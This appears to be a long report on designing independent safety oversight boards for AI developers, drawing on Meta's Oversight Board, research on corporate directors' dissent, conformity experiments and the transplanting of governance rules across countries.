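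On 1 October, two days after the White House announced its accord with six developers, the board published an open letter to the people building AI, titled *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (2026). According to Sina Finance's *Meta 监督委员会致 AI 企业公开信称* (2026), the board argued that any oversight body needs a diverse membership, must not operate in isolation and must be independent of the companies it oversees. The accord's committees would struggle to meet the last condition because their members are directors of those companies.

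All these writers have a stake in the oversight board model. The board is looking for work outside Meta as Meta's funding shrinks, and the Oversight Board's *Working in Partnership*, a page for potential clients, advertises members who have lived in close to 30 countries. In July 2026 the board published a study of ten AI models, though no AI company had publicly shown interest in working with it, according to Engadget's *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression*. The members' stake is a reason to discount their praise for the board and give more weight to their criticisms, especially Yoshino's admission that relying on one company's money was a mistake.

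### What would have to change for AI

The most serious objection to using the Oversight Board as a model for AI is that it acts too late. It normally has 90 days to decide a case, and up to 30 in an urgent one, and by then the post has usually been up or down for weeks. The delay does limited harm because Meta can restore a post in seconds, but nobody can recall a model whose weights thousands of people have downloaded. The founding member calls a body that responds only to individual cases after the harm "structurally too slow for AI". An AI board would need the power to veto a model before its release, and it would have to work faster. At a developer that launches a major model every two months, a 90-day review would still be under way when the next model was ready.

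An AI oversight board would also have more trouble getting information, because nearly all the evidence about an unreleased model is inside the company. Anyone can look at a Facebook post, so Meta's board and the public can judge much of the evidence themselves, but the board has still struggled to get information from Meta. When it reviewed the suspension of Donald Trump's account in 2021, it asked Facebook 46 questions, and the company declined to answer seven. Later that year, the board complained that Facebook had not been fully forthcoming about a program that gave special treatment to about 5.8 million prominent users.

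The board's study of ten models shows what outsiders can do without a company's help. The researchers asked each model for things like protest materials and satire about particular governments. The models were more likely to discourage protest against governments that restrict speech, and they often cited those countries' laws even though the researchers were in Australia. Meta had no role in the study, although one of its models was tested. But the board could run these tests only because the models were already public. To test a model before release, it would need the developer's permission or a contract that guaranteed access.

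Publishing its reasons is the board's best protection against quietly giving in to the company, but a safety board at an AI developer would find this practice difficult to copy. A full explanation of why a model is too dangerous to release could show readers how to misuse it or reveal trade secrets to competitors. A safety board could instead publish its decision, the vote and a short summary, and give the details to a regulator. Outsiders would then know that the board had refused a release, but they would have to trust its reasons.

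Human rights law would also be less useful to an AI safety board. It has well-developed tests for whether a restriction on speech is necessary and proportionate, but none for whether a 1% chance of a catastrophe is acceptable. Kevin Frazier, a law professor who interviewed Yoshino with Klonick, doubted that any board would have the expertise and time for questions such as whether to build an AI agent that could replace 10,000 workers within days. In response to a similar point, Yoshino said that the rules about independence and openness apply to AI better than the board's work on individual rights does. If so, a safety board would need another standard, such as risk thresholds that the developer sets in advance and can't loosen on its own.

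A proposal published by Lawfare describes a court-like system as far better suited to AI than the Oversight Board. Users could press a button to flag responses that seemed to break the model's basic rules, and the court would draw its cases from these flags. This might handle complaints about refusals or political bias well, but it could not replace a veto because it would still start after release.

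Critics also worry that a private board makes a company look accountable and so discourages governments from regulating it. Yoshino says he has seen no evidence of this and points out that the EU still passed the Digital Services Act, its main law on online platforms. The board didn't prevent regulation, then, but nobody knows whether the law would have been stricter without it.

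## Statistical studies of company directors

Meta's Oversight Board is a single case, and no AI developer's board has a record long enough for statistical analysis. Researchers have far more data on the directors of ordinary companies, including how thousands of them voted. Most of this research measures profits, share prices or honest accounting, so it bears on safety only indirectly.

Companies choose their own directors, which makes the effect of independent directors hard to measure. A company in trouble may add independent directors to reassure investors, which makes independence look bad for business. A well-run company may welcome critical directors, who then find little to criticize. The better studies therefore use comparisons that the company didn't choose, such as between two directors voting on the same proposal, or between companies that a law forced to change their boards and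 companies that already complied.

### How often boards refuse

*What do boards really do?* (Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach, 2013) uses unusually good evidence, the minutes of a year of board meetings at each of eleven Israeli companies in which the state held a large stake. The boards disagreed with the chief executive only 2.5% of the time, and they were given a single option on 99% of issues.

The 2011 working paper by Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach covers 402 board meetings and 2,459 decisions and updates. Boards were less likely to refuse proposals on business issues (1%) than on personnel and benefits (4.5%). When one company had to replace a major strategic partner, the chief executive chose the new one and told the board, which later approved the legal documents.

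Votes don't capture everything these boards did. They asked for more information on 8% of issues and took some initiative of their own on another 8%. In 63% of meetings, they did at least one of these things or voted against the chief executive's wishes. Two of the boards thought their company's proposed budget was much too large. One demanded cuts and a new budget, which counts as a disagreement in the statistics. The other gave in after the chief executive replied that such interference came close to a vote of no confidence, and its objection isn't counted.

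During the year, four of the eleven companies replaced their chief executive or were in the process of doing so. In at least two cases, the board had pushed out a chief executive who seemed to be leaving by choice. One of these executives had stopped reporting the company's operating figures to the board because they had become so bad. The directors took many months to agree that he should go, and the company then publicly thanked him for his contribution.

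Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach describe what boards do without trying to show what causes it. Their sample is also limited to eleven companies in one small country, and the minutes leave out private conversations. Ministers appointed the directors, who earned between $185 and $350 a meeting. The researchers expected better-paid directors to be more active.

Still, the low refusal rate is a useful benchmark. A safety committee that made ten major decisions a year and refused 2.5% of them would refuse one every four years on average. It would have a 60% chance of refusing none of its first 20 proposals. An AI developer could give outsiders better evidence by publishing how often its committee asked for more information or changed a proposal. These figures would reveal nothing dangerous about the models.

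### Who dissents, and when

Since 2004, Chinese listed companies have had to disclose how their independent directors vote. *Reputation Concerns of Independent Directors* (Jiang, Wan and Zhao, 2016) uses these disclosures to collect all 859 proposals up to 2012 that at least one independent director voted against or abstained on. Jiang and colleagues estimate that dissent occurred in about 0.6% of board meetings, and in most disputed votes only one director dissented.

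One study compared Chinese independent directors who voted on the same proposal, so differences in company, date or proposal can't explain why one objected and another didn't. The average independent director in a split vote had a 34% chance of dissenting. The chance was about five percentage points lower for directors in their first term than for those in their second. Chinese independent directors can serve only two three-year terms at a company, so a second-term director can't lose reappointment by dissenting. Directors with social ties to the company's leaders were less likely to dissent, while those with a public reputation were more likely to.

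This method works only for votes on which directors disagreed, so it provides little information about the other 99% of meetings. When Jiang and colleagues instead compared directors across companies, those in their first term no longer dissented less. The researchers think managers are less likely to bring dubious proposals to directors who are ready to object, so bolder directors have less to oppose. This is rare statistical evidence of managers giving way in advance, although bolder directors may also choose better-run companies.

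Ma and Khanna (2013), in *Independent Directors' Dissent on Boards*, found that 27% of dissent in their Chinese sample came in the 60 days before either the director or the board's chair left, a period that makes up only 4% of a director's average tenure. Dissent was therefore about nine times as frequent in those 60 days as in the rest of the term. The published version (2015) adds that directors dissent more once the chair who appointed them has gone, which Ma and Khanna attribute to directors feeling indebted to the person who gave them the seat.

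Ma and Khanna controlled for differences between companies and boards, but a company in trouble may both lose its chair and give its directors more to object to. The finding about second terms doesn't have this weakness, and it points the same way. Together, the two findings favor a single long, non-renewable term. Anthropic's trustees, by contrast, need their colleagues' votes every year to stay on. However, a single term wouldn't remove gratitude to whoever made the appointment, and a member who holds back her objections until her last two months is of little use to a board that reviews releases all year.

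The evidence on directors' professions is less consistent. Jiang and colleagues found that lawyers were the most likely to dissent and that the chairs and chief executives of other companies were the least likely. Ma and Khanna found no significant difference for lawyers, accountants or academics. These findings are not enough to predict how Vas Narasimhan, who runs Novartis, will behave on Anthropic's safety committee, but a committee made up entirely of chief executives would be a questionable choice.

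### What dissent achieves and what it costs

About 92% of the disputed Chinese proposals passed anyway. The typical board had nine directors, only three of them independent, so the dissenters could rarely win a vote. Their objections had an effect mainly through people outside the company. Press coverage rose to more than four times its normal level in the week of the dissent, share prices fell by 2% to 2.6% on average, and the securities regulator nearly always investigated. Ma and Khanna measured a smaller fall in share prices, of about 1%.

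None of this could have happened if the votes had been secret, as they are in the United States. If a member of OpenAI's committee votes against a release and loses, nobody has to tell investors or officials. A developer could fix this by reporting every dissenting vote on a release to a regulator.

Compulsory disclosure may also reduce the number of recorded objections. Khanna and Ma (2013), in *Independent Directors’ Dissent on Boards*, suspect that Chinese boards try harder to settle disagreements beforehand because they must disclose any that remain. This is good if managers improve the proposal, but not if they pressure the director into giving in. Objections are also not always a sign of good oversight. *Dissenting Directors*, a study of Italian companies, points out that dissent can be disruptive and badly motivated.

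Directors who dissent are more likely than others to lose their seats at the company where they object. In Jiang and colleagues' sample, 10.7% of dissenters left before the end of their term, compared with 7.1% of other directors, and companies reappointed 45% of dissenters and 56% of the rest. The researchers can't be certain that dissent caused the departures. But dissenters who sat on several boards didn't leave their other seats unusually often, so they weren't simply retiring.

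It is unclear whether other companies later reward directors who dissent. Jiang and colleagues found that dissenters gained 0.15 more board seats elsewhere over three years than colleagues on the same board. Ma and Khanna found that dissenters were more likely to stop being directors altogether, at an estimated cost of more than 10% of their annual income. The two samples differ in that, according to Jiang and colleagues, Ma and Khanna used opinions that independent directors issue jointly, not individual votes. *Does independent directors' monitoring affect reputation?*, another Chinese study, also found that vigilant directors lost seats and got no long-run reward.

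Dissenters at AI developers might do worse than these directors, because only a handful of companies build frontier models and there are few similar seats to move to. They might also do better, since an academic or a retired official may not want another seat.

Newer research looks at punishment instead of reward. *Directors' Incentives from Potential Penalties*, published in *Management Science*, compares Chinese directors' votes before and after the regulator penalized someone in their network of fellow board members for negligence. After the penalty, the directors were more likely to vote against management, and the effect lasted. It was stronger when the two directors shared a profession, which makes it more plausible that the penalty caused the change. However, connected directors may also face similar problems at the same time.

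Penalties can also drive directors away. In *The Economics of Independent Director Exit and Voice*, Yang studied a Chinese law that sharply raised the fines for failing to detect false accounts. More directors resigned, particularly at companies that were more likely to misreport, which most need careful directors. The AI laws in California, New York and the EU fine companies rather than individual board members, so they create neither effect directly. A legislator adding personal fines would have good reason to exempt members who had recorded an objection.

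### Whether independent directors improve a company

For years researchers found no reliable link between independent directors and company performance. Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas (2010) offered an explanation in *When are outside directors effective?* Adding outsiders helps performance if they can easily learn about the company and hurts it if they can't, so the two effects cancel out when averaged across companies.

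Their comparison relies on the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 and the stock exchange rules that followed it, which required more independent directors. Some US companies already complied, while others had to add independent directors. If performance then changed more at the companies that had to add them, the new directors are a likely cause. The researchers used financial analysts' profit forecasts to measure how hard a company was to understand. They assumed a company was hard to understand if few analysts followed it, if their forecasts were far from the actual result, or if the analysts disagreed with one another.

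A 2007 draft by Duchin and colleagues used data on 2,897 companies from 1996 to 2005. The table shows its estimates for a typical (one standard deviation) increase in the share of outside directors. Figures in the published version may differ.

| Cost of learning about the company | Annual profit as a share of assets | Market value relative to assets |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 1.6 percentage points higher | 11% higher |
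| High | 2.2 percentage points lower | 17.8% lower |

The comparison is good but imperfect. The companies that had to change their boards may have differed from the rest in other ways, and the same reforms imposed new accounting rules that probably cost some companies more than others.

An outsider also needs enough standing to act on what she knows. *Powerful Independent Directors* (Fogel, Ma and Morck, 2014) measured directors' power by how well connected they were. It found that powerful independent directors blocked unsound mergers and forced out chief executives who performed badly, while other independent directors did neither. Well-connected people may join better companies to begin with, so the researchers also looked at how share prices changed when powerful independent directors died suddenly, because companies don't plan those departures.

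### Directors who arrive after the chief executive

Under US rules, a director can count as independent even if the chief executive picked her. Coles, Daniel and Naveen (2014), in *Co-opted Boards*, therefore counted how many directors at US companies had joined after the chief executive took office. Suppose eight of a board's nine directors are independent, but six of the eight joined after the chief executive did. The board is 89% independent by the usual measure, but only 22% of its members are independent directors who do not owe their seats to the chief executive.

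The second figure, the share of directors who joined after the chief executive, predicted oversight better. As that share rose, boards became less likely to dismiss chief executives for poor results and paid them more without tying pay more closely to performance. The main doubt is that the share rises the longer a chief executive stays, and those who stay longest may deserve to.

The measure has a bigger problem at AI developers whose founders are still in charge, because every outside director arrived after the chief executive and so counts as co-opted. It would treat a director elected by Anthropic's trust the same as one picked by Dario Amodei. It would also class Paul Christiano as co-opted at OpenAI, despite his public doubts about the company's safety. Outsiders would learn more by asking who chose each member and who can remove them.

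The review *Two Decades of Board Co-Option Research* shows that later research on co-opted boards has reached mixed conclusions. *Not clawing the hand that feeds you* found that these boards are less likely to adopt rules for taking back executives' pay, especially when the company is more likely to need them. But *The bright side of co‐opted boards* found more innovation at companies with these boards, apparently because managers worried less about losing their jobs if a project failed. At an AI developer, this job security could encourage long-term safety research or a reckless release.

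CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Co-Opted Boards Lead to Anti-Takeover Provisions* (2025) reports that co-opted directors have become more common in the United States since 2002. It links them to rules that make a company harder to buy and treats those rules as a sign of weak governance. By that standard, the special vote of Anthropic's founders would count as a fault even if it protected safety.

Chief executives can also respond to an independent board by changing the people around them. Kim and Lu's *Unintended Consequences of the Independent Board Requirement on CEO Power* compared US companies that had to make their boards more independent with companies that already complied. Chief executives in the first group filled more of the top jobs with people they had hired, promoted or previously worked with. A board may have no inside source like the two who informed OpenAI's directors in 2023 if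 its chief executive is surrounded by loyal managers.

### Members from abroad

Studies of foreign directors appear at first to conflict. In *Globalizing the boardroom*, Masulis, Wang and Xie (2012) studied US companies with independent directors based in other countries. These companies made better acquisitions in the directors' home regions, but the directors often missed meetings. The companies were also more likely to deliberately misreport their finances, paid their chief executives more and were less likely to dismiss them for poor results. They performed worse too, especially if they did little business in the director's home region.

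An earlier version, Masulis and Wang's *Are Foreign Directors Valuable Advisors or Ineffective Monitors?*, found such directors at 14.6% of the companies in the S&P 1500, a broad index of US shares, between 1998 and 2003. It compared each company with itself over time, so permanent differences between companies can't explain its results. But a company could recruit a foreign director just as it begins a difficult expansion abroad, and the expansion could be what hurts it.

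In *The Brain Gain of Corporate Boards*, Giannetti, Liao and Yu (2015) found that Chinese companies performed better after hiring directors with foreign experience. Provinces introduced policies at different times to attract talented emigrants home, so the researchers could compare companies in provinces that had more returnees to hire with similar companies elsewhere. The result would be misleading if provinces introduced these policies alongside other help for business. A summary of the research with the same title suggests that returnees may monitor managers better because they have fewer local ties.

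The two results are compatible because the US companies' directors had to travel from abroad, while most of the Chinese companies' directors had returned home, spoke the language and could attend meetings. Experience abroad may also make directors more willing to object. Ma and Khanna found that Chinese directors with foreign experience dissented more, although Jiang and colleagues found no separate effect of a foreign degree.

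A US developer that wants to understand South Korea could therefore appoint someone who has worked there for years and now lives in California. That person would miss fewer meetings than a member in Seoul, but might know less about what Korean officials currently want. Video calls have made attendance easier since 2003, though they don't change the time difference. The acquisitions result suggests members abroad are most valuable on questions about their own region. An Australian member, for example, could probably have told OpenAI not to report the Medicare breach to an inbox meant for tips from the public.

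### What carries over to AI developers

The finding about how easily outsiders can understand a company is the most relevant to AI, but also the easiest to misapply. Anthropic's shares have traded on the stock market since November 2026, so many analysts will probably follow the company, and they may forecast its profits quite accurately. If they do, Duchin and colleagues' measure will class Anthropic as easy for outsiders to understand. But analysts can forecast profits accurately without knowing whether the company's next model would help someone build a biological weapon.

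A comparable measure for safety would record how many outside evaluators have real access to a developer's models, how much they disagree about the risks, and how often a model surprises them after release. By that standard, outsiders have great difficulty getting information at every leading developer, although OpenAI's agreements with four evaluators should make it easier. A poorly informed safety board would probably make worse decisions, as poorly informed directors seem to do in business. The US evidence can't show whether such a board would tend to block harmless models or approve dangerous ones.

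Lower profit does not mean that a safety board has failed. Suppose a board delays a model for six weeks, which loses the company $1.2 billion in sales but removes a 1% chance of $500 billion in damage. The delay prevents $5 billion in expected damage. Most of that damage would have fallen on people outside the company, so its accounts would show little except the lost sales. In a study that measured profit, the delay would therefore look like a bad decision.

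Time spent on oversight can also leave directors less time for advice. Faleye, Hoitash and Hoitash (2009), in *Killing the Goose that Lays the Golden Egg?*, found that boards monitored better but gave weaker strategic advice when most independent directors sat on at least two of the three main committees. A developer might accept weaker advice in return for better safety oversight, and it could reduce the loss of advice by keeping safety committee members off the pay and audit committees.

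Of the outcomes in these studies, false accounting is the closest to a safety failure, because managers have to hide something from the people who check them. A board that overlooks false profits might also overlook false claims about safety tests. But accountants have agreed rules for deciding whether a profit figure is false, and regulators have decades of cases. Safety boards have no such rules or cases, so even a diligent member who cannot easily be removed may struggle to prove that managers have misled her.

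## Experiments and surveys on speaking up in different cultures

Recorded dissent was rare among both Chinese and Israeli directors, but vote counts can't show whether culture kept anyone quiet. Psychologists have studied this more directly by putting people from different countries in the same awkward situation or asking them the same questions. Culture seems to affect how readily people disagree with a group, but having an ally, or a boss who welcomes criticism, seems to matter more.

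### Asch's lines

In *Opinions and Social Pressure*, Asch (1955) described a test of whether people will contradict a group that is plainly wrong. Seven to nine male college students took turns saying aloud which of three lines was as long as a fourth. All but one, the student being tested, were secretly working for Asch and gave the same wrong answer in 12 of the 18 rounds.

People make mistakes on this task less than 1% of the time when nobody is pressing them. Under pressure, 123 students went along with the wrong answer 36.8% of the time. About a quarter of them never gave in, while others gave in nearly every time. In interviews afterwards, all those who had yielded underestimated how often, so a board member who believes she judges for herself may be mistaken.

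Students made errors 3.6% of the time when one person opposed them, 13.6% when two did and 31.8% when three did, but adding more opponents made little further difference. When one other person answered correctly, errors fell to a quarter of their previous level. Errors also fell, to 9%, when a dissenter gave an answer that was more wrong than the majority's.

In the earlier calculation of when a board member will dissent, an ally helped by raising her chance of winning. Asch's students had no vote to win, so their ally must have helped by making disagreement less unpleasant or by making them surer of what they saw. If the ally joined the majority after six rounds, the student gave in about as often as students who had never had an ally. If he left the room for an appointment instead, errors rose less. A dissenter who resigns from a board may therefore discourage the remaining dissenters less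 than one who changes sides.

Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, repeated Asch's experiment at the University of Bern and analyzed the answers of 202 people. The error rate was 33%, close to the original, and fell to 25% when they paid one Swiss franc for each correct answer. On a political question, 72% of participants agreed that trade unions should have more power when the rest of the group said so, compared with 29% when the group said the opposite. The gap averaged 38 percentage points across five such questions. This gap compares groups pushing in opposite directions, so it overstates how far people moved from what they would have said alone.

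Higher stakes can make people conform more when a task is hard. Franzen and Mader describe an earlier experiment with 90 people in which the chance of a $20 prize roughly halved conformity on an easy task but increased it on a hard one. Judging whether an AI model is dangerous is hard, so an unsure board member may follow the majority because the decision is important. Choosing members by personality probably won't solve the problem. Franzen and Mader found no convincing link between conformity and intelligence or self-esteem, and only openness to new experience seemed to reduce it.

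### Whether some cultures conform more

*Culture and Conformity* (Bond and Smith, 1996) combined 133 experiments like Asch's, with 4,627 participants in 17 countries. The average error rate was 29%, and rates in individual experiments ranged from 0% to 60%. Bond and Smith tested whether people conform more in collectivist cultures, where people are expected to put the goals of a group, such as their family or workplace, ahead of their own. They used country scores for individualism, the opposite of collectivism, that Geert Hofstede had calculated from surveys of a US multinational's staff.

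People conformed more in collectivist countries. Each extra point on the individualism scale went with a fall in conformity of 0.007 standard deviations (a standard deviation is a typical distance between one person and the average). The United States scores 91 and Japan 46, which implies about a third of a standard deviation more conformity in Japan, or roughly 9 percentage points more wrong answers. For Singapore, which scores 20, the predicted gap with the United States is about 15 percentage points. These differences are substantial, but smaller than the effect of having a single ally in Asch's experiments, which cut errors by almost 28 percentage points.

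The evidence that the link exists is stronger than the evidence for its size. Two other sets of culture scores, from separate surveys, showed a link in the same direction. However, 97 of the 133 experiments took place in the United States, and ten of the other 16 countries contributed only one each. The Japanese results also vary widely. One early experiment found less conformity among Japanese students than among Americans, and another found far more conformity when the majority were the participant's friends than when they were strangers. In a later experiment, which Franzen and Mader cite, 40 Japanese men made errors 25% of the time, the same as Bond and Smith's average for exact repetitions of Asch's experiment.

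The Japanese results suggest that conformity depends on who the majority are. In the US experiments, people conformed less when the majority belonged to a different group from their own, but this effect was no longer statistically significant once Bond and Smith included the other countries. This is therefore only a modest argument for choosing some board members from outside the AI industry, since they may care less about its approval.

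Bond and Smith also tested power distance, the degree to which people in a country accept unequal authority, and found that it did not predict conformity. This is unsurprising, because the students in Asch's experiments were disagreeing with equals, much as a director does when disagreeing with other directors. An engineer in Singapore who thinks her boss is hiding a flaw would have to challenge someone with authority over her.

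### A survey of one company in 24 countries

The best evidence on employees and their bosses comes from *Breaking the Silence Culture* (Huang, Van de Vliert and Van der Vegt, 2005), which analyzed a 1997 survey of 136,018 people in 421 units of one multinational. Everyone worked for the same company, so differences between employers can't explain the results. The setting also resembles an AI developer with offices in several countries. The researchers measured silence by how often people ticked "no opinion" on 21 questions about topics such as their last appraisal and the quality of local management.

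Staff in countries with high power distance held back slightly more. Power distance explained about 2% of the variation between units, after the researchers allowed for national wealth, individualism and the make-up of the workforce. Two features of the workplace explained another 16%. One was formal involvement, meaning how far staff took part in activities such as quality meetings and team-building programs. The other was an open climate, in which staff thought they could challenge established methods and talk frankly to their superiors without reprisals.

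In countries with low power distance, units with more formal involvement had less silence whether or not the climate was open, but in countries with high power distance this was true only if the climate was open. A developer that holds monthly safety meetings in London and Singapore might therefore hear concerns in London but only polite agreement in Singapore, unless the Singapore managers have shown that they welcome criticism. Legal protection for staff who report dangers may have the same limitation, although the survey didn't test this.

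Country averages are a poor guide to any particular office. Belgium had the highest rate of "no opinion" answers (21%) and Portugal and Turkey had the lowest (7%), yet all three have nearly the same power distance score. The rate was 15% in the United States and 14% in India. Individuals typically differed from their own country's average by about 18 percentage points, while country averages typically differed from the overall average by less than four. Even if random ticking explains some of the variation between individuals, nationality is a very weak predictor of whether a person will speak up.

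Huang and colleagues acknowledge that people who ticked "no opinion" may simply not have had one. The survey was anonymous, so it can't show who would object to a manager in person. The results are correlations, so an open climate may encourage people to speak up, or outspoken staff may create an open climate. Neither South Korea nor mainland China was among the 24 countries.

People also stay silent for different reasons. *International differences in employee silence motives* (2021), a survey of 8,222 people in 33 countries, distinguishes fear, resignation, selfishness and the wish to protect others. The distinction matters because job security helps employees who are afraid, while resigned employees need to see that an earlier warning changed something.

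### How disagreement brings out information

Dissent can improve a decision even when the dissenter is wrong. In *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006) asked 135 groups of three German students to choose an airline pilot from four candidates. The best candidate had seven good points and three bad ones, and each of the others had four good and six bad. In most groups, each member received only part of the information, and that part made the best candidate look worse than the rest. These groups could find the right answer only by pooling what their members knew.

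| Before the discussion | Groups that chose the best candidate |
|---|---|
| All three preferred the same wrong candidate | 2 of 28 (7%) |
| They disagreed, but all were wrong | 12 of 46 (26%) |
| They disagreed, and one was right | 26 of 42 (62%) |
| All three had the full information | 19 of 19 (100%) |

Groups that disagreed talked for about 26 minutes, compared with 15 for groups that agreed, and they mentioned more of the facts. In one group that agreed, the members told each other whom they preferred, found that it was the same person, and ended the discussion without mentioning a single fact.

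An AI developer's board could make the same mistake if one member had read the cybersecurity tests, another the biology tests and a third the incident reports, and each thought the release looked fine. Disagreement would help, but when the students in a group disagreed and were all wrong at first, the group still chose badly nearly three-quarters of the time. Giving every member all the information worked far better. Real boards have a harder task than the students, who knew that a correct answer existed and that their group had the facts to find it.

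It is unclear whether more disagreement helps further. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues found that groups with three different preferences did no better than groups with one dissenter. Earlier, *The dissemination of critical, unshared information in decision-making groups* (Brodbeck, Kerschreiter and colleagues, 2001) had reported a large advantage for groups with three different preferences. But that experiment offered only three options, so someone in those groups always started with the right one.

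### Appointed devil's advocates

A board whose members all agree could ask one of them to argue the other side. In experiments published in 2001, Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, and her colleagues tested how well this works. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes one of the experiments. Participants who favored low compensation in a legal case all read the same arguments from someone who favored high compensation. Some believed that this person meant them, while others believed that the experimenter had asked him to play devil's advocate.

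The devil's advocate mostly led people to think up more reasons for the view they already held. In another experiment, according to Varol (2018), only sincere dissent increased the number and quality of solutions that people proposed to a problem. Nemeth's explanation, in the Behavioral Scientist interview *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, is that nobody can have a real argument with a person who is pretending.

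Other research is more favorable to devil's advocates. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues cite two reviews that conclude the technique improves group decisions, although it may do so partly by giving the discussion more structure. *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment* (2009) found that groups were less likely to persist with a losing investment if they used a devil's advocate and their members already disagreed. Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002) compared devil's advocates with real disagreement and found that real disagreement did more to keep groups from looking only for information that supported their first choice. A devil's advocate is therefore a reasonable addition to a board with real dissenters but a poor replacement for them.

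### How far the findings apply to boards

Nearly all the laboratory evidence comes from students who risked only brief embarrassment. Directors have legal duties, experience and a reputation to protect, which should make them bolder. Some of Asch's students came to think the majority was right but kept disagreeing because they felt obliged to report what they saw, so a clear duty to give one's own opinion may help directors speak up. But a director may lose a valuable seat by dissenting, and board papers are harder to judge than the lines in Asch's experiment. The experiments don't establish which of these differences matters more.

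Researchers also dispute what culture scores measure. Hofstede's surveys date from 1967 to 1973, and conformity in US experiments has fallen since the 1950s, so cultures evidently change. Bond and Smith note that collectivism centers on the work group in Japan but on the family in Chinese societies, where it may have less effect on a board meeting. They argue that crude scores probably make the link between collectivism and conformity look weaker than it is. Their argument supports the general finding, but not using a score to predict how one person will behave.

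They also question whether "conformity" is the right word. Someone who agrees in public and disagrees in private may be showing tact. A chair who phones each member before a meeting might hear objections they wouldn't raise in front of colleagues, although no experiment here tested this.

### Practices the evidence supports

Some evidence supports having people write down their views before a discussion. Macmillan's textbook chapter *Conformity* lists prior commitment to a different opinion among the things that make people less likely to conform. But the student groups choosing a pilot went wrong partly because members arrived with a favorite and compared favorites before comparing facts. It would be safer for board members to write down their concerns and the evidence for them, discuss those, and only then vote. *Listing and Structuring of Discussion Content* supports the discussion step,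 since people who listed and organized all the information were more likely to find the best option.

The evidence for secret votes is weaker than one might expect. Bond and Smith found no significant difference in conformity between experiments in which the majority heard the participant's answer and those in which it didn't, although the textbook says that people conform more when they answer in front of the group.

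| Practice | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|
| Appoint at least two members who are independent of management | Strong in the laboratory, where one ally removed most conformity |
| Give every member all the test results | Strong in the laboratory, for problems with a known answer |
| Collect written concerns before discussion and vote last | Moderate and indirect |
| Train managers abroad to invite criticism, as well as holding formal meetings | Moderate, from a very large survey that can't establish cause |
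| Appoint a devil's advocate | Mixed, and weaker than real dissent |
| Vote in secret | Mixed |
| Choose members by nationality to get more dissent | Very weak |

China and South Korea legally require ethics committees to have at least one outsider. A lone outsider among employees who agree with one another is in much the same position as the student in Asch's experiment, and appointing a second would make it easier for the first to object.

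## What happens when governance rules are copied from one country to another

The idea that a company's board needs outsiders came to much of the world from the United States, where companies developed the role of independent director. Regulators in Seoul, Beijing, Tokyo and Mumbai later wrote the role into their own rules. Their experience is the closest available evidence of how a safety committee designed in California might work in Seoul or Hangzhou.

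### Whether a rule survives the move

Lawyers have debated for fifty years what happens to a rule copied from another country. Watson (1974), in *Legal Transplants*, argued that laws seldom grow out of the society that uses them, because lawmakers mostly borrow. His main evidence was Roman private law, which much of Europe adopted centuries after ancient Rome fell. Siems (2018), in *Malicious legal transplants*, quotes Watson's summary that "borrowing, even mindless, is the name of the legal game". Lawyers have to argue from authority, so an existing foreign rule suits them better than one they invented.

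Legrand, in *A Impossibilidade de "Transplantes Jurídicos"*, the Portuguese translation of a 1997 article, denied that legal transplants happen. He argued that a country can copy the words of a rule, but people there give them their own meaning, so the result is a different rule. For example, a New York lawyer may read "independent director" as someone who can stand up to the chief executive, while people in a country where family companies are common may think of a respected friend of the family who doesn't work for the business.

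Watson replied that he had never expected a copied rule to work as it did in its original country. He compared it to a tomato seedling planted in different soil, where it may flourish or wither. Much of the disagreement is therefore about what "transplant" means.

Teubner (1998), in *Legal Irritants*, disagreed with both Legrand and Watson. He objected that Legrand couldn't explain the many rules that had moved quickly and smoothly between Western countries, and that Watson paid too little attention to the remaining ties between law and society. His example was a European directive that made British judges apply the principle of good faith to consumer contracts, after British courts had called such a duty "unworkable in practice". He expected lawyers to rework the principle to suit British business, rather than reject it or absorb it unchanged, and he expected the law around it to change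 too. His account is the most useful for oversight boards because a copied board may end up doing something its designers never intended.

### A test across 49 countries

Berkowitz, Pistor and Richard (2001), in *Economic Development, Legality, and the Transplant Effect*, tested whether it matters how a country received its law. They classed ten of 49 countries, including England, France and the United States, as "origins" because they had largely developed their own legal systems. The other 39 had taken theirs from abroad, mostly in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries.

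The study classified 11 of the 39 countries as receptive, either because the country had adapted the foreign law or because its people already knew the basic principles. Japan was classed as having adapted the law because it first drafted its civil code on French lines, then switched to a mainly German model and left room for local custom. Australia and Canada counted as familiar with English law because settlers had brought it there. The study classified the other 28 countries as unreceptive. Colombia, for example, copied the Spanish commercial code of 1829 almost blindly, and the few changes it made showed little understanding of how they would affect business.

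The researchers then combined five ratings from 1980 to 1995 into an index of how well legal institutions worked. The ratings covered the courts, the rule of law, corruption, and the risks that the government would seize property or break contracts. Other things being equal, unreceptive countries scored about 0.7 standard deviations lower than origin countries, while receptive countries scored as well as origin countries. Taking French law instead of English law was associated with a smaller drop, of about 0.5 standard deviations. The three groups hardly differed in how well their written laws protected shareholders and creditors, so the gap was mostly in how the law worked in practice.

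Berkowitz and colleagues attribute the result to local demand for the law. People take cases to court, hire lawyers and press for better judges when they understand a law and find it useful. Without this support, the law's institutions stay weak.

The test has some weaknesses. The researchers had to judge for themselves which countries were receptive, and settlers brought much more than a legal code to Australia and Canada. Membership of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, was associated with a bigger difference in the index than receptiveness was. The study also covers whole legal systems over a century or more, whereas a company can create a committee quickly. Still, the study is a good reason to ask who in the new country would want to use an oversight board.

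### What a controlling owner changes

Independent directors became important in the United States because large companies had thousands of small shareholders who couldn't monitor managers on their own. Many large Asian companies have a founding family or a government as their main owner, and that owner can monitor managers directly. The other investors need protection from the main owner, whose votes usually decide who sits on the board.

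Puchniak, Baum and Nottage compared several Asian jurisdictions in *Independent Directors in Asia* (2017) and found that the title of independent director had spread almost everywhere, but the directors' work varied widely and often looked little like the US original. Under Singapore's 2001 governance code, for instance, independent directors had to be independent of management but not of large shareholders, so a controlling family's trusted adviser could qualify until the code was revised in 2012.

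### South Korea's size threshold

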